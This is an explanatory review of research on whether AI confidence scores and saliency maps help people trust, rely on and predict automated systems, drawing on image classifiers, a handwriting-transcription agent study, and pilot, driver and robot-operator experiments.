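# Do confidence scores and saliency maps help people rely on AI systems and predict what they will do?

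## Scores, saliency maps and how their usefulness is tested

An automated system can display a confidence score or a saliency map with its output. A confidence score expresses how likely the output is to be right. A saliency map highlights the regions of an image that, according to an algorithm, most affected the output. Both are used when a program makes a recommendation and a person decides, as in reading medical scans. In principle, seeing how sure the system is, or which part of an image drove its answer, should help people judge when to accept the answer and when to look again. Researchers have tested this idea in experiments that show the score or map to only some participants.

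### From an image to an output

An image classifier is a program that assigns labels to pictures. Many of the classifiers in the experiments are convolutional neural networks, which are layered programs with numerical settings (weights) that are adjusted by training on labelled examples. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) used one that covers 20 kinds of object, including horses, cats and trains. For each photograph, the network computes a classification score between 0 and 1 for every label. The system reports an object only if its score is above a threshold, which someone has to choose. Alqaraawi and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each label that best balanced finding the objects present against raising false alarms.

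Suppose a photograph of a horse by a fence scores 0.62 for "horse", 0.30 for "train" and 0.03 for "cat", and the thresholds for these labels are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.40. The system outputs "horse" and "train". "Horse" is a true positive, "train" is a false positive, perhaps because the fence resembles rails, and the absence of "cat" is a true negative. If "horse" had scored 0.40, the system would have missed the animal, a false negative, even though 0.30 was enough to report a train. A score therefore means little to a user who does not know the threshold. Users also have less chance of questioning a false negative than a false positive, because only a false positive puts a wrong label on the screen.

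### Calibration

A user who reads "0.8" will probably take it for an 80% chance of being right. That reading is correct only if the system is calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as follows, for every value of p:

P(output is correct, given confidence p) = p

A confidence score of 0.8 means that 80 out of 100 outputs with that score should be correct. To check this, researchers sort outputs into bands by confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of outputs that were correct. Here is an invented example with 100 outputs.

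| Displayed confidence | Outputs | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The usual summary, expected calibration error, is the average gap weighted by the number of outputs in each band, which here is (50 × 0.05 + 30 × 0.10 + 20 × 0) / 100 = 0.055. This system is overconfident, because its average confidence is 83.5% but it is right only 78% of the time. Good calibration alone would not make the display useful. If the system gave every output a score of 0.78, it would have no calibration error, but the scores would not help users decide which outputs to check.

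A network's raw score need not be a probability of being right, because of how the network produces it. Where each picture has exactly one label, the last step is usually the softmax formula, which converts the network's raw values z into scores:

score for label k = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Raw values of 3, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The formula guarantees positive numbers that add up to 1, but it doesn't ensure that outputs scored 0.84 are correct 84% of the time. Training can make the scores too high relative to the network's accuracy. It rewards a high score on the correct label, so once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, the remaining way to improve is to raise those scores further. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network's average confidence on test images was well above its accuracy, while a much older five-layer network's average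 confidence was close to its accuracy.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the raw values by one number chosen on held-out data. Dividing by 2 turns the scores above into about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The ranking of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does not change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes.

It is no longer safe to assume that models are overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared older and newer image models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found that the newer ones were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their scores indicated. Rescaling the scores of one newer model, ConvNeXt, with a method called temperature scaling cut its calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. The correction worked only on images like those used to fit it. On heavily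 corrupted images, it made another newer model's calibration worse. Designers who want to display a probability therefore have to measure calibration on the kind of input their users will provide.

### How saliency maps are made

Four families of method account for most of the maps in the experiments. The oldest of the four uses gradients. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compute how much the score S for a label would change if each pixel I changed very slightly:

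M = |∂S/∂I|

A gradient saliency map is brightest at the pixels where a small change would move the score most. For a colour image, each pixel's brightness is the largest gradient magnitude across the three colour channels. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network. A later variant, guided backpropagation, lets only positive gradients through and produces maps that look like outlines.

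Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works on a late layer of the network instead of on the pixels. That layer holds a stack of small grids, A₁, A₂ and so on, each of which registers where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. The method first gives each grid a weight, then adds the weighted grids and discards negative values:

αₖ = average over grid k of ∂y/∂Aₖ

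map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Here y is the label's score before softmax. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid is only 14 by 14 cells. It becomes a set of soft blobs when stretched to the size of the photograph. These can single out the cat in a picture of a cat and a dog, but not the stripes on its coat.

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the score itself among the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output and work back one layer at a time, under the constraint that the total stays constant. If unit k has relevance Rₖ, then unit i, which feeds into it with activation aᵢ through weight wᵢₖ, receives

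Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

If k has a relevance of 1 and its two inputs contribute 3 and −1, the inputs receive relevances of 1.5 and −0.5, which still add up to 1. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the label and negative relevance as evidence against it. Alqaraawi and colleagues showed positive relevance in red and negative relevance in blue.

The fourth family needs no access to the inside of the network. Its best-known member is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed for classifiers of any kind. For images it runs as follows:

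1. Divide the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels (super-pixels).
2. Make many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score, f.
4. Fit a simple linear model, g, that predicts the score from which patches are visible. The fit minimises Σ π(f − g)², where the weight π is larger for copies closer to the original.
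5. Highlight the patches with the largest positive weights in g.

The result depends on choices unrelated to the classifier. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) explains that the number of patches varies with the segmentation algorithm, and that someone has to choose the colour that covers hidden patches.

### What a map leaves out

A saliency map shows which parts of an image mattered to a model, but the viewer has to work out what it was about those parts that mattered. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, whose map highlights the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. A viewer cannot tell from the map whether the colour or the shape of those parts mattered, or how much they mattered compared with the feathers. Relevance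 propagation does assign a number to each pixel, but that number applies only to that picture and does not measure how far the score would fall in a new photograph with the stripe out of view.

Saliency maps cannot highlight causes that have no specific location in an image. Alqaraawi and colleagues give contrast and lighting as examples. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that labels any sepia-toned picture "retro", which no choice of patches can explain. Missing evidence is equally hard to show. When a system fails to detect a horse, the map for "horse" is often nearly blank.

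A saliency map that looks sensible to a doctor is weak evidence about what the network used. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested maps for a breast-scan classifier by deleting the most highlighted patches first and recording how fast the network's confidence fell. In malignant cases, all the label-specific methods marked the lesion, but their results on the deletion test differed substantially. The results also depended on how patches were deleted. When they were painted black, no method did much better than deletion in random order, whereas blocking them inside the network showed clear differences between the methods. The classifier was right on only 57% of test cases, so the ranking of methods may not hold for better classifiers.

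### Five outcomes that can come apart

A score or map can "help" in several senses. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting, checking, overriding or ignoring an output. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting or checking wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance. Decision accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct, regardless of whether the user or the AI system was responsible. In an output prediction task, people predict what the model will output for a new input before they see its answer. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, treat success at this task as the test of whether someone has understood a model.

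A hypothetical technician sorts 100 wildlife photographs with a system that labels 80 of them correctly. She is short of time and accepts every output, so her reliance is total. Her decision accuracy is 80%, up from the 70% she would reach alone, but her reliance is not appropriate because she also accepts all 20 errors. She may still give the system a low mark for trust on a questionnaire and be unable to guess how it will label the next photograph. A colleague who has noticed that it labels every animal on snow a wolf could predict its outputs well without ever accepting one.

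Such gaps are common enough that one measure cannot substitute for another. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that trust affects whether people intend to rely on a system, but time pressure and workload also affect whether they actually do. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared three kinds of saliency map and found no difference in how much participants trusted the classifier, although one kind, Grad-CAM, improved participants' abilities the most.

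Appropriate reliance is the hardest of the five to measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on it and found several competing definitions. It is difficult to judge when the person and the system agree. If a user would have said "horse" anyway and the system says "horse", the traditional definition counts a correct final answer as appropriate reliance, though the user may have ignored the system. A stricter definition counts only cases where the two differ at first. Applying it requires collecting the user's own answer before showing the advice, which 20 of the 22 experiments did. This makes the experiments somewhat less realistic, since few people outside a laboratory write down their own answer before looking at the system's.

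### When a score should change what a user does

A simple calculation shows what appropriate reliance on a score would look like. Let p be the probability that an output is right, E the cost of letting an error through and C the cost of checking. Assume for now that a check always finds and fixes the error. Accepting the output unchecked has an expected cost of (1 − p) × E, and checking it costs C. The user should therefore check whenever

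(1 − p) × E > C

or, put another way, whenever p is below 1 − C/E. If a check takes 2 minutes and an error costs 15 minutes of later repair, the cut-off is 1 − 2/15, or about 0.87. An output marked 0.80 carries an expected loss of 3 minutes and deserves a check. At 0.95 the expected loss is 45 seconds, and the user should let it go.

Applied to the 100 outputs in the calibration example, with a 2-minute check, the rule gives the following total costs in minutes:

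| Cost of an error | Check below | Accept everything | Check everything | Follow the displayed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 88 | 200 | 88 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 330 | 200 | 175 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 660 | 200 | 250 |

When an error loses the user little time, every score lies above the cut-off, so seeing the scores doesn't change what the user does. When an error loses 15 minutes, the scores fall on both sides of the cut-off and following them saves time. At 30 minutes per error, the user loses more time by following the scores than by ignoring them and checking everything. This is because outputs marked 0.95 are right only 90% of the time, so each carries an expected loss of 3 minutes rather than the 1.5 minutes the score implies. A small calibration error can do real damage, but only if the displayed score and the true accuracy fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

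This also assumes that checking catches every error. If the user catches only a fraction d of errors when checking, the left-hand side shrinks to d × (1 − p) × E, so a low score is hardly worth acting on for someone who can rarely tell a right answer from a wrong one.

People seem to make a rough version of this trade-off without being told to. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that users are less likely to over-rely when a mistake would be embarrassing, as in an email to a boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. Researchers can also use the calculation as a benchmark. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares participants with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. It separately measures what participants lose by following the system too often or too rarely and what they lose by failing to tell its good advice from its bad.

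### Baselines, groups and null results

An experiment on scores or maps needs a baseline in which people do the same task without them. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that two early LIME experiments on text classifiers lacked one. Participants with explanations picked the better of two classifiers and improved a poor one, but the experiments don't show how well they would have done without the explanations. Colin and colleagues score an explanation by how much more accurately people predict the network's output with it than at baseline. They also added a control in which people see a map computed without reference to the network. If that map helps as much as the real one, the benefit comes from simply having something to look at.

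A between-group design gives each condition to different people. If the same participants saw the pictures first without maps and then with them, any improvement could come from practice. Colin and colleagues also hide the maps during the test, because a map of the test picture can reveal the answer.

When a study compares separate groups of people, differences in ability can hide a real effect unless the groups are large. In Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment, showing classification scores made no statistically significant difference to how well people predicted the network's outputs (F = 1.938, p = 0.169). The p-value means that if scores had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this big in about 17 of 100 such experiments. This null result does not prove that scores have no effect.

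The experiment had 64 participants, half of whom saw scores, and individual results had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. These figures give a difference of a little under 4 points between the two halves, with a standard error of about 2.7. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, runs from about 2 points in one direction to about 9 in the other, so the true effect could be zero or fairly large. An experiment of this size would miss a true difference of 5 points more often than it would detect it, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 150 people.

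Kares and colleagues calculated before recruiting that they needed 174 participants in three groups, and 166 took part. They criticise an earlier comparison of Grad-CAM and LIME that found similar accuracy for both. That study had 20 participants and five predictions per condition, which was too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

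## A handwriting-recognition agent that showed its confidence

Experiments on confidence displays usually require participants to deal with the system's output, but outside the laboratory people can also ignore a system and do the work themselves. Verame, Costanza and Ramchurn gave 60 participants that option in *The Effect of Displaying System Confidence Information* (2016). Their system was an agent, a program that works in the background on the user's behalf. They measured reliance by how many of the agent's outputs participants dealt with and how many they accepted without looking. They also recorded the share of tasks completed correctly and the money earned. They did not measure trust by questionnaire or ask anyone to predict the agent's output.

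### The choice participants faced

Nearly all the participants were students or staff at a university. They had 30 minutes to complete up to 30 tasks, in any mix of two kinds. In the manual task, they corrected the grammar of a six-line English paragraph, for example by changing "are" to "is". In the agent task, they dealt with a document that the agent had transcribed from handwriting. A new transcription joined a queue on the screen roughly every 30 seconds, and the participant could do one of three things with it:

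- review it against the handwriting and correct any wrong letters
- accept it without looking, which the researchers call blind acceptance
- ignore it.

The documents were in Filipino, which none of the participants knew, so they had to compare the two versions letter by letter instead of scanning for misspelt words. Agent tasks took 49 seconds on average and grammar tasks 35, so using the agent had a drawback, as it often does in practice.

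Half the participants saw a confidence level next to each transcription, from "very low" to "very high", and the row's colour was stronger at higher levels. The other half, the baseline, saw the same queue without levels or colours. Verame and colleagues split each half across three payment schemes, making six groups of ten people. The first scheme paid everyone £6 regardless of performance. The second paid 50p for an error-free transcription and 20p for a fully corrected paragraph, and the third reversed those rates. The second and third schemes capped earnings at £10.

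The study used different payment schemes to test whether participants' choices in the laboratory responded to consequences, and they did. Agent tasks made up 69% of the tasks participants completed when agent tasks paid better, 25% under the flat fee and 16% when grammar tasks paid better.

### Why the researchers simulated the agent

The handwriting-recognition agent was simulated, in what is known as a Wizard-of-Oz design. A researcher had typed out the documents in advance and planted errors in them, such as an "n" for an "h". This kept the agent's performance consistent and let the researchers decide how many errors went with each confidence level. No participant suspected the simulation, according to Verame's (2018) doctoral thesis, *Helping Users Adopt and Delegate Agency to Autonomous Agents in Everyday Life*, which gives a fuller account of the experiment.

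The table shows the errors planted at each confidence level and the choices of participants who saw the levels. The last two columns are averages across participants. Someone who ignored confidence would have about 20% in every row.

| Confidence level | Documents with an error | Wrong letters per document | Share of completed agent tasks | Share of blind acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 1 of 6 | 0.16 | 31% | 55% |
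| High | 0 of 6 | 0 | not stated | 30% |
| Medium | 3 of 6 | 0.5 | 19% | 5% |
| Low | 5 of 6 | 2.0 | 17% | 3% |
| Very low | 5 of 6 | 2.3 | 19% | 7% |

The confidence levels were words, so they can't be checked for calibration in the strict sense, which requires comparing stated probabilities with actual accuracy. Verame and colleagues note that the levels only roughly tracked the errors, and transcriptions rated "very high" were slightly less accurate than those rated "high". But the levels still separated good transcriptions from bad ones well. In the top two levels, 11 of 12 documents had no errors, compared with 2 of 12 in the bottom two.

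The researchers did not explain how the agent determined its confidence, but participants could judge how reliable the confidence levels were because the screen showed a running count of their correct submissions. Few users of ordinary software get such prompt feedback. Verame and colleagues also assumed that the confidence information was reliable, and they left the effect of unreliable confidence to later research.

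### More use of the agent

Participants completed more agent tasks when they could see confidence levels. Verame and colleagues report the number for each group of ten people:

| Payment scheme | Confidence hidden | Confidence shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 50 | 94 |
| Agent tasks paid better | 184 | 194 |
| Grammar tasks paid better | 28 | 66 |
| Total | 262 | 354 |

The groups add up to 616, although the paper gives a total of 621. The researchers tested the share of each participant's completed tasks that were agent tasks, and confidence information raised that share significantly (p < 0.05).

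Most of the extra use came from people with little financial reason to use the agent. Where agent tasks paid better, participants were already using it heavily, and the display added only ten tasks. This pattern is weak evidence at best, because the interaction between display and payment was not significant and one or two heavy users can greatly change the total in a group of ten. The display may also have led some people to use the agent who would otherwise have avoided it. Of the 30 participants who saw confidence levels, 24 dealt with at least one transcription, compared with 19 of the 30 who did not see them.

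Blind acceptance also rose significantly (p < 0.05) and was concentrated at the top two levels. Participants accepted "very high" documents significantly more often than "high" ones, even though the "high" ones contained no errors. They were evidently following the labels more closely than the small difference in accuracy warranted. The 7% at "very low" may come from a single person. Its standard deviation of 26 points is what would result if one participant in fifteen made all their blind acceptances at that level and nobody else made any there. Verame mentions two people who accepted a low-confidence document by mistake.

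The confidence display also coloured the queue, so some of the extra use could be due to the panel being more noticeable. However, the interviews suggest that most participants read the levels as information about accuracy. Of the 30 who saw the levels, 17 said that documents marked "high" or "very high" were very accurate, seven thought the levels were unimportant, and six did only grammar tasks.

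The 17 people used the confidence information in different ways. A history student accepted everything marked "high" or "very high", which he had found "good enough to not warrant a review", and checked the rest. Others began with the low levels, where they could expect to find errors. One student found the accurate documents boring to read, so she left them until time was short and then accepted them all. The paper reports that 15 people put high-confidence documents first and 2 put low-confidence ones first. The thesis reports 11 and 6, apparently because it moves four people who left the high-confidence documents until the end into the second group. Both accounts imply that 13 of the 17 blindly accepted high-confidence documents.

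Eight people in the baseline group also accepted transcriptions blindly, but for other reasons. Some took a chance on making easy money or were running out of time, and three were bored and wanted to try the software.

### Whether more use was better use

Appropriate reliance here would mean accepting the error-free transcriptions and reviewing the others. Participants accepted 126 transcriptions without reviewing them, and 99 of those (79%) were correct. The paper doesn't give the equivalent figure for reviewed transcriptions, but we can calculate it from the totals. Participants completed 621 tasks with the agent, 503 of them correctly, so they must have reviewed 495 transcriptions and submitted 404 of those (82%) without errors.

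The three-point gap could be due to chance. Reviewing may still have helped, because accepted documents came largely from levels where errors were rare, whereas 14 of the 30 documents in the full set contained an error. If the reviewed documents were an even mix of levels, about 231 of the 495 had an error before review and 91 still had one afterwards. Reviewing would then have fixed about three in five faulty documents.

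With that estimate, we can apply the checking rule from the previous section. For someone earning 50p per correct transcription, reviewing a document from the top two levels was worth about 2.5p on average (1/12 × 0.6 × 50p), while reviewing one from the bottom two was worth about 25p. A review took most of a minute, so it made sense to accept documents from the top two levels and check those from the bottom two.

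Participants who saw the levels came fairly close to this. On average, 85% of their blind acceptances were at the top two levels. Accepting documents in the proportions shown in the table would give about 80% correct, compared with 53% for accepting them at random. This is the study's best evidence that confidence information both increased and improved reliance.

Neither publication breaks down the 27 wrongly accepted transcriptions by whether people saw the confidence levels, so overreliance cannot be compared between those who did and those who did not. People who saw the levels accepted more documents, so they may have accepted more errors in total even if a smaller proportion of their acceptances was wrong.

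Neither the share of tasks completed correctly nor the money earned differed significantly between people who saw the agent's confidence and people who did not. Verame and colleagues suggest that participants made unproductive use of the time they saved, for instance by spending it on tasks they found more challenging.

A simpler explanation is that even if people had become much better at choosing which transcriptions to accept, overall accuracy would have risen by only a percentage point or two. The accuracy measure included 1,088 grammar tasks, which the display could not help with, and blind acceptances made up only 7% of all completed tasks.

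Earnings had little room to differ either. Only 40 participants were on performance pay, and they averaged £8.65 or £9.52, depending on the scheme, out of a possible £10. Individual earnings varied so much that average earnings with the two displays would have had to differ by about 80p to be significant. Participants also had little to gain from saving time, because even the slowest groups, at about 50 seconds per task, needed only 25 of the 30 minutes to complete 30 tasks.

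Verame and colleagues conclude that designers should display confidence where possible to increase the uptake of autonomous systems. Their results support this for systems whose confidence is informative. The thesis makes the stronger claim that displaying confidence helps people avoid relying on an agent too much or too little. The pattern of acceptances fits that claim, but the experiment did not show that people who saw confidence made fewer mistakes.

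### Earlier studies of everyday technology

Verame and colleagues cite studies of pilots and robot operators, who had to engage with the automation, and several studies of everyday applications. The findings on everyday applications conflict partly because the studies measured different outcomes.

Two experiments on memory aids come closer to showing that displaying confidence helps people use a system better. In the first, from Antifakos, Schwaninger and Schiele's *Evaluating the Effects of Displaying Uncertainty in Context-Aware Applications* (2004), 24 students briefly saw ten numbers to remember. A simulated memory aid then suggested which numbers they had seen, with a reliability of 60%, 75% or 90%. Participants recalled more of the correct numbers when the screen displayed the reliability, especially when the suggestions were good. They did not, on average, choose more wrong numbers.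 In the second experiment, ten people packed numbered objects into a box. They also made more correct choices when the reliability was displayed, with no significant change in wrong ones.

Unlike the handwriting study, these experiments found an improvement in decision accuracy. The comparison is flawed, though, because the memory aid's reliability stayed the same throughout a block of trials when the screen displayed it, but varied at random in the baseline block. Participants may have done better partly because they had time to get used to an aid of constant reliability.

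*Towards Improving Trust in Context-Aware Systems by Displaying System Confidence* (Antifakos, Kern and colleagues, 2005) measured people's stated intentions to check a phone's automatically chosen ring setting. Fourteen people watched short videos of everyday situations and rated whether they would check the setting. They were less inclined to check when they could see that the phone's confidence was 0.9 or 0.7, but displaying a confidence of 0.5 had no such effect. Verame and colleagues summarise this study as showing that people became more willing to review the settings, which is nearly the reverse of its main result. Antifakos and colleagues interpret the reduced checking as a sign of greater trust, but their participants never experienced the consequences of a wrong setting, such as a phone ringing in a lecture.

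Lim and Dey (2011) studied people's understanding and impressions of context-aware applications, which infer the user's situation from sensors. According to Verame and colleagues, displaying confidence improved users' impressions when confidence was mostly high, but users tended to lose trust in the application's abilities when it was mostly low. Accurately showing low confidence can thus make a system less attractive, so the increase in use found with the handwriting agent may not extend to a system whose confidence is usually low. Two in five of that agent's documents were marked "low" or "very low", but an equal number were at the top two levels, so participants had some they could accept.

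The apparent exception in this literature is a study of a program that filled in web forms on mobile phones. In *Visualization of Uncertainty in Context Aware Mobile Applications* (2006), Rukzio, Hamard and colleagues asked 18 students to check 20 completed forms each for errors in their personal details. On some forms, green, yellow and red marks showed how likely each of the seven fields was to be correct. The paper reports that the colours made people slightly slower and slightly more prone to error, and later authors cite it for that result. But the differences were small. On forms with two errors, checking took 6.7 seconds with colours and 6.3 without, and participants' error rates were 12% and 11%. The paper found no significant differences in time.

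A more worrying result came from a form with one error in a red field and another in a green field, on which participants made six mistakes in 18 attempts. Some found the red error but missed the green one. This looks like overreliance on the green mark, although participants made only two mistakes on a form with errors in two green fields.

All 18 participants said they had paid no attention to the colours, and they had little reason to. Across the test forms, about 12% of green fields contained an error, compared with 28% of yellow fields and 28% of red fields, so red did not indicate a higher risk of error than yellow. Checking a whole form also took only six or seven seconds. With the handwriting agent, by contrast, a review took most of a minute, and documents at the bottom two confidence levels were ten times as likely to contain an error as those at the top two.

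## Pilots, drivers and robot operators shown how sure the automation is

Pilots and drivers may have only seconds to respond, often while doing something else, and they may have to take over the controls as well as judge the output. In the handwriting study, by contrast, participants could leave a transcription in the queue for as long as they liked, and an uncorrected letter cost them at most 50p. Experiments with pilots and drivers mostly measure reliance and how well the flight or drive goes, and several also include questions about trust.

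### An icing aid that was sometimes wrong

Ice changes how an aircraft flies and can make it stall (suddenly lose lift). Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) explain that pilots find these changes hard to sense, and that ordinary icing sensors mainly detect the ice, not its effect on the aircraft. They describe a system that would estimate that effect and inform the crew. A correct diagnosis matters because the remedies can be nearly opposite. A pilot lowers the nose if the wing is stalling, but pulls back on the controls if the tailplane is stalling.

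An inaccurate aid can be worse than no aid. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an experiment in which 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display, which describes the icing, and nine had a command display, which gives instructions for handling it. Accurate information from either display improved how pilots handled the icing. With inaccurate information, pilots did worse than those who had no aid, especially with the command display.

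McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tried to help pilots tell good advice from bad. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using an icing aid based on a neural network. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability, which Price (2012) gives as 70% in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*. The other half saw the aid's confidence in its current advice and in its advice on the previous four trials.

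Showing how confident the aid is in each recommendation could help a pilot decide which ones to follow. Suppose the aid is right on 20 of 28 approaches. A pilot who knows only that it is right about 70% of the time has no reason to trust one recommendation more than another, and following all of them means following eight wrong ones. Now suppose a display marks 20 recommendations "high", of which 18 are right, and eight "low", of which two are right. A pilot who follows only the "high" ones follows two wrong recommendations instead of eight, but has to diagnose the other eight cases without help, including two in which the aid was right.

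The pilots who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. According to Price, pilots who knew only the overall reliability made twice as many errors and followed wrong advice more often, especially when their workload was high. The updated display therefore improved both performance and appropriate reliance. However, estimating how often the aid is right is different from predicting its next output.

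The experiment has three weaknesses:

- **No unaided group.** Both groups had the aid and knew something about its reliability. The results favour updated confidence over a single overall figure, but they don't show that pilots with the updated display did better than they would have done alone.
- **Two changes at once.** The updated display combined current confidence with a short history. The history may have helped pilots notice that the aid was getting better or worse, so the benefit may not come from the current value alone.
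- **Small groups.** With 15 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about as large as the standard deviation between people. Significant results from experiments this small tend to exaggerate the true effect. The doubling of errors is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

McGuirl and Sarter also tested whether the confidence display drew attention away from other tasks. The pilots had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which occurred once per session, and both groups missed every one. Price reports that McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display added no burden. But Price points out that when everyone misses every failure, the test cannot show whether one display demands more attention than another.

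### Drivers deciding when to take over

In the driving experiments, the car steers and brakes by itself while the driver does something else, and the driver has to take over when the automation cannot handle the situation. Timing matters much more here than with advice on a screen. Under the checking rule from the first section, acting on a doubt is worthwhile when d × (1 − p) × E > C. Here, d is the share of automation errors that the driver can still prevent by taking over, so it shrinks as the danger gets closer.

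Suppose a car's confidence of 0.95 means a 5% chance of a crash if the driver does nothing. Count the harm of a crash as 100 units and the effort of taking over as 2. With ten seconds to spare, a driver might prevent 80% of crashes, so taking over avoids 0.8 × 0.05 × 100 = 4 units of expected harm and is worth the effort. With one second left, the driver might prevent only 20%, so taking over avoids just 1 unit and isn't worth it. A confidence score that would help the driver early on can therefore be useless if it appears too late.

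Confidence displays seem to help drivers respond in time. In a 2013 experiment, Helldin and colleagues showed drivers the car's confidence as seven bars on the instrument panel. Drivers who saw the bars took control faster than those who didn't, and could also spend longer on tasks other than driving. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, used a simple symbol to signal uncertainty. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol had a longer time to collision, which is the time left before the car would hit something if nothing changed. They also understood better that the system could fail, yet they gave it higher trust ratings.

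Helldin and colleagues' result is encouraging only if the display is reliable. Drivers who look away from the road because the bars are high are relying partly on the display instead of watching for problems themselves. If the bars are high when the car is making a mistake, these drivers are less likely to notice it. Drivers took over faster when the display warned them, but they might take over more slowly than drivers without a display when it fails to warn them.

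Reading the display also takes attention. In the *Automation Transparency* simulator study, uncertainty information helped drivers calibrate their trust and stay aware of the situation, and they adjusted their behaviour to several levels of uncertainty. But their workload rose and they did worse on their side task. This finding and the extra time for other tasks that Helldin and colleagues found can both be true, because a driver can spend longer on a side task and still do it badly if they spend part of that time glancing at the display.

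Sound may reduce the problem, because people can hear a warning while looking elsewhere. In *Using Human–Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Driving*, Shull, Gaspar and colleagues compared three-stage confidence feedback given by sound and image together, the same feedback given by image only, and no feedback. Their findings tentatively suggest that drivers may take over better with sound and image together than with image only or no feedback. This fits the idea that a visual display competes with everything else the driver has to look at.

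A confidence value can also slow people down. In *Can you rely on me*, 49 people sat in a simulated automated car that could not predict with certainty what a pedestrian would do. The car displayed its planned action, and participants could enter their own decision to stop or drive on. They took longer to do so when the display included a confidence value. They may have been thinking more carefully, which would be welcome when checking a document, but even a short delay can matter in a car, which travels about seven metres in half a second at 50 km/h.

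### When the displayed confidence is wrong

In most of these experiments, it is hard to tell whether people are responding to the display or to the automation itself. Price makes this criticism of an earlier target-detection study by Spain and Bliss, in which participants complied more when the aid's confidence was high. The aid was also more accurate on those trials, so participants may have been responding to its accuracy rather than to the display. Separating the two effects requires a display that is sometimes wrong.

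In *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, Lee and Pitts put 20 participants in a driving simulator and varied how accurately the displayed confidence reflected the car's reliability. Drivers made more correct takeover decisions, and trusted the system more, when the two matched. They must have relied on the display to some extent, because the match should have made no difference if they had judged the car only by how it drove. With so few drivers, the experiment gives only a rough idea of how strongly an inaccurate display misleads people.

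*An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications* describes how drivers reacted to a car that warned them when its confidence fell. The warnings matched the real need to take over either perfectly or poorly, and drivers either could or could not see why the car was starting to drift out of its lane. When the warnings matched poorly and the cause was hard to see, drivers were least likely to take over before a drift began, and some responded later. Drivers made fewer late responses when the warnings matched perfectly.

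The paper discusses these results as "cry wolf" effects, in which people stop acting on an alarm that has often been false. The drivers still judged the warnings useful and acceptable, whether or not they matched. A designer relying on their opinions would have missed the harm from the poor warnings.

The two driving experiments show different ways an inaccurate display can fail. Drivers who follow it take over at the wrong times, and those who have learned to discount it may ignore a correct warning. Their experience with the display probably affects which happens. A simulator session can include many failures in an hour, so participants quickly learn how much to trust the display. Someone who owns an automated car may go months without a failure and have little chance to learn this. Drivers in a simulator also know they cannot be hurt, which may make them more willing to leave the automation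 in control.

### Robot operators switching modes

People operating a robot remotely can often steer it themselves or let it steer. They respond to changes in its performance even without being told how confident it is. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) made a robot's autonomous driving less reliable at different points in a run. These drops in reliability affected operators' trust, as well as when and how often they switched between manual and autonomous driving. But trust was more strongly related to the operators' own actions than to the robot's performance.

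In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) studied the effect of feedback about the robot's confidence. They measured trust during the run because ratings given afterwards can depend too heavily on how the run began and ended. According to *Designing Robots for Humans*, a presentation by Yanco, one of the researchers, the feedback made no difference to trust, but operators chose better when to steer and when to let the robot steer. They also switched modes more often and had a higher workload.

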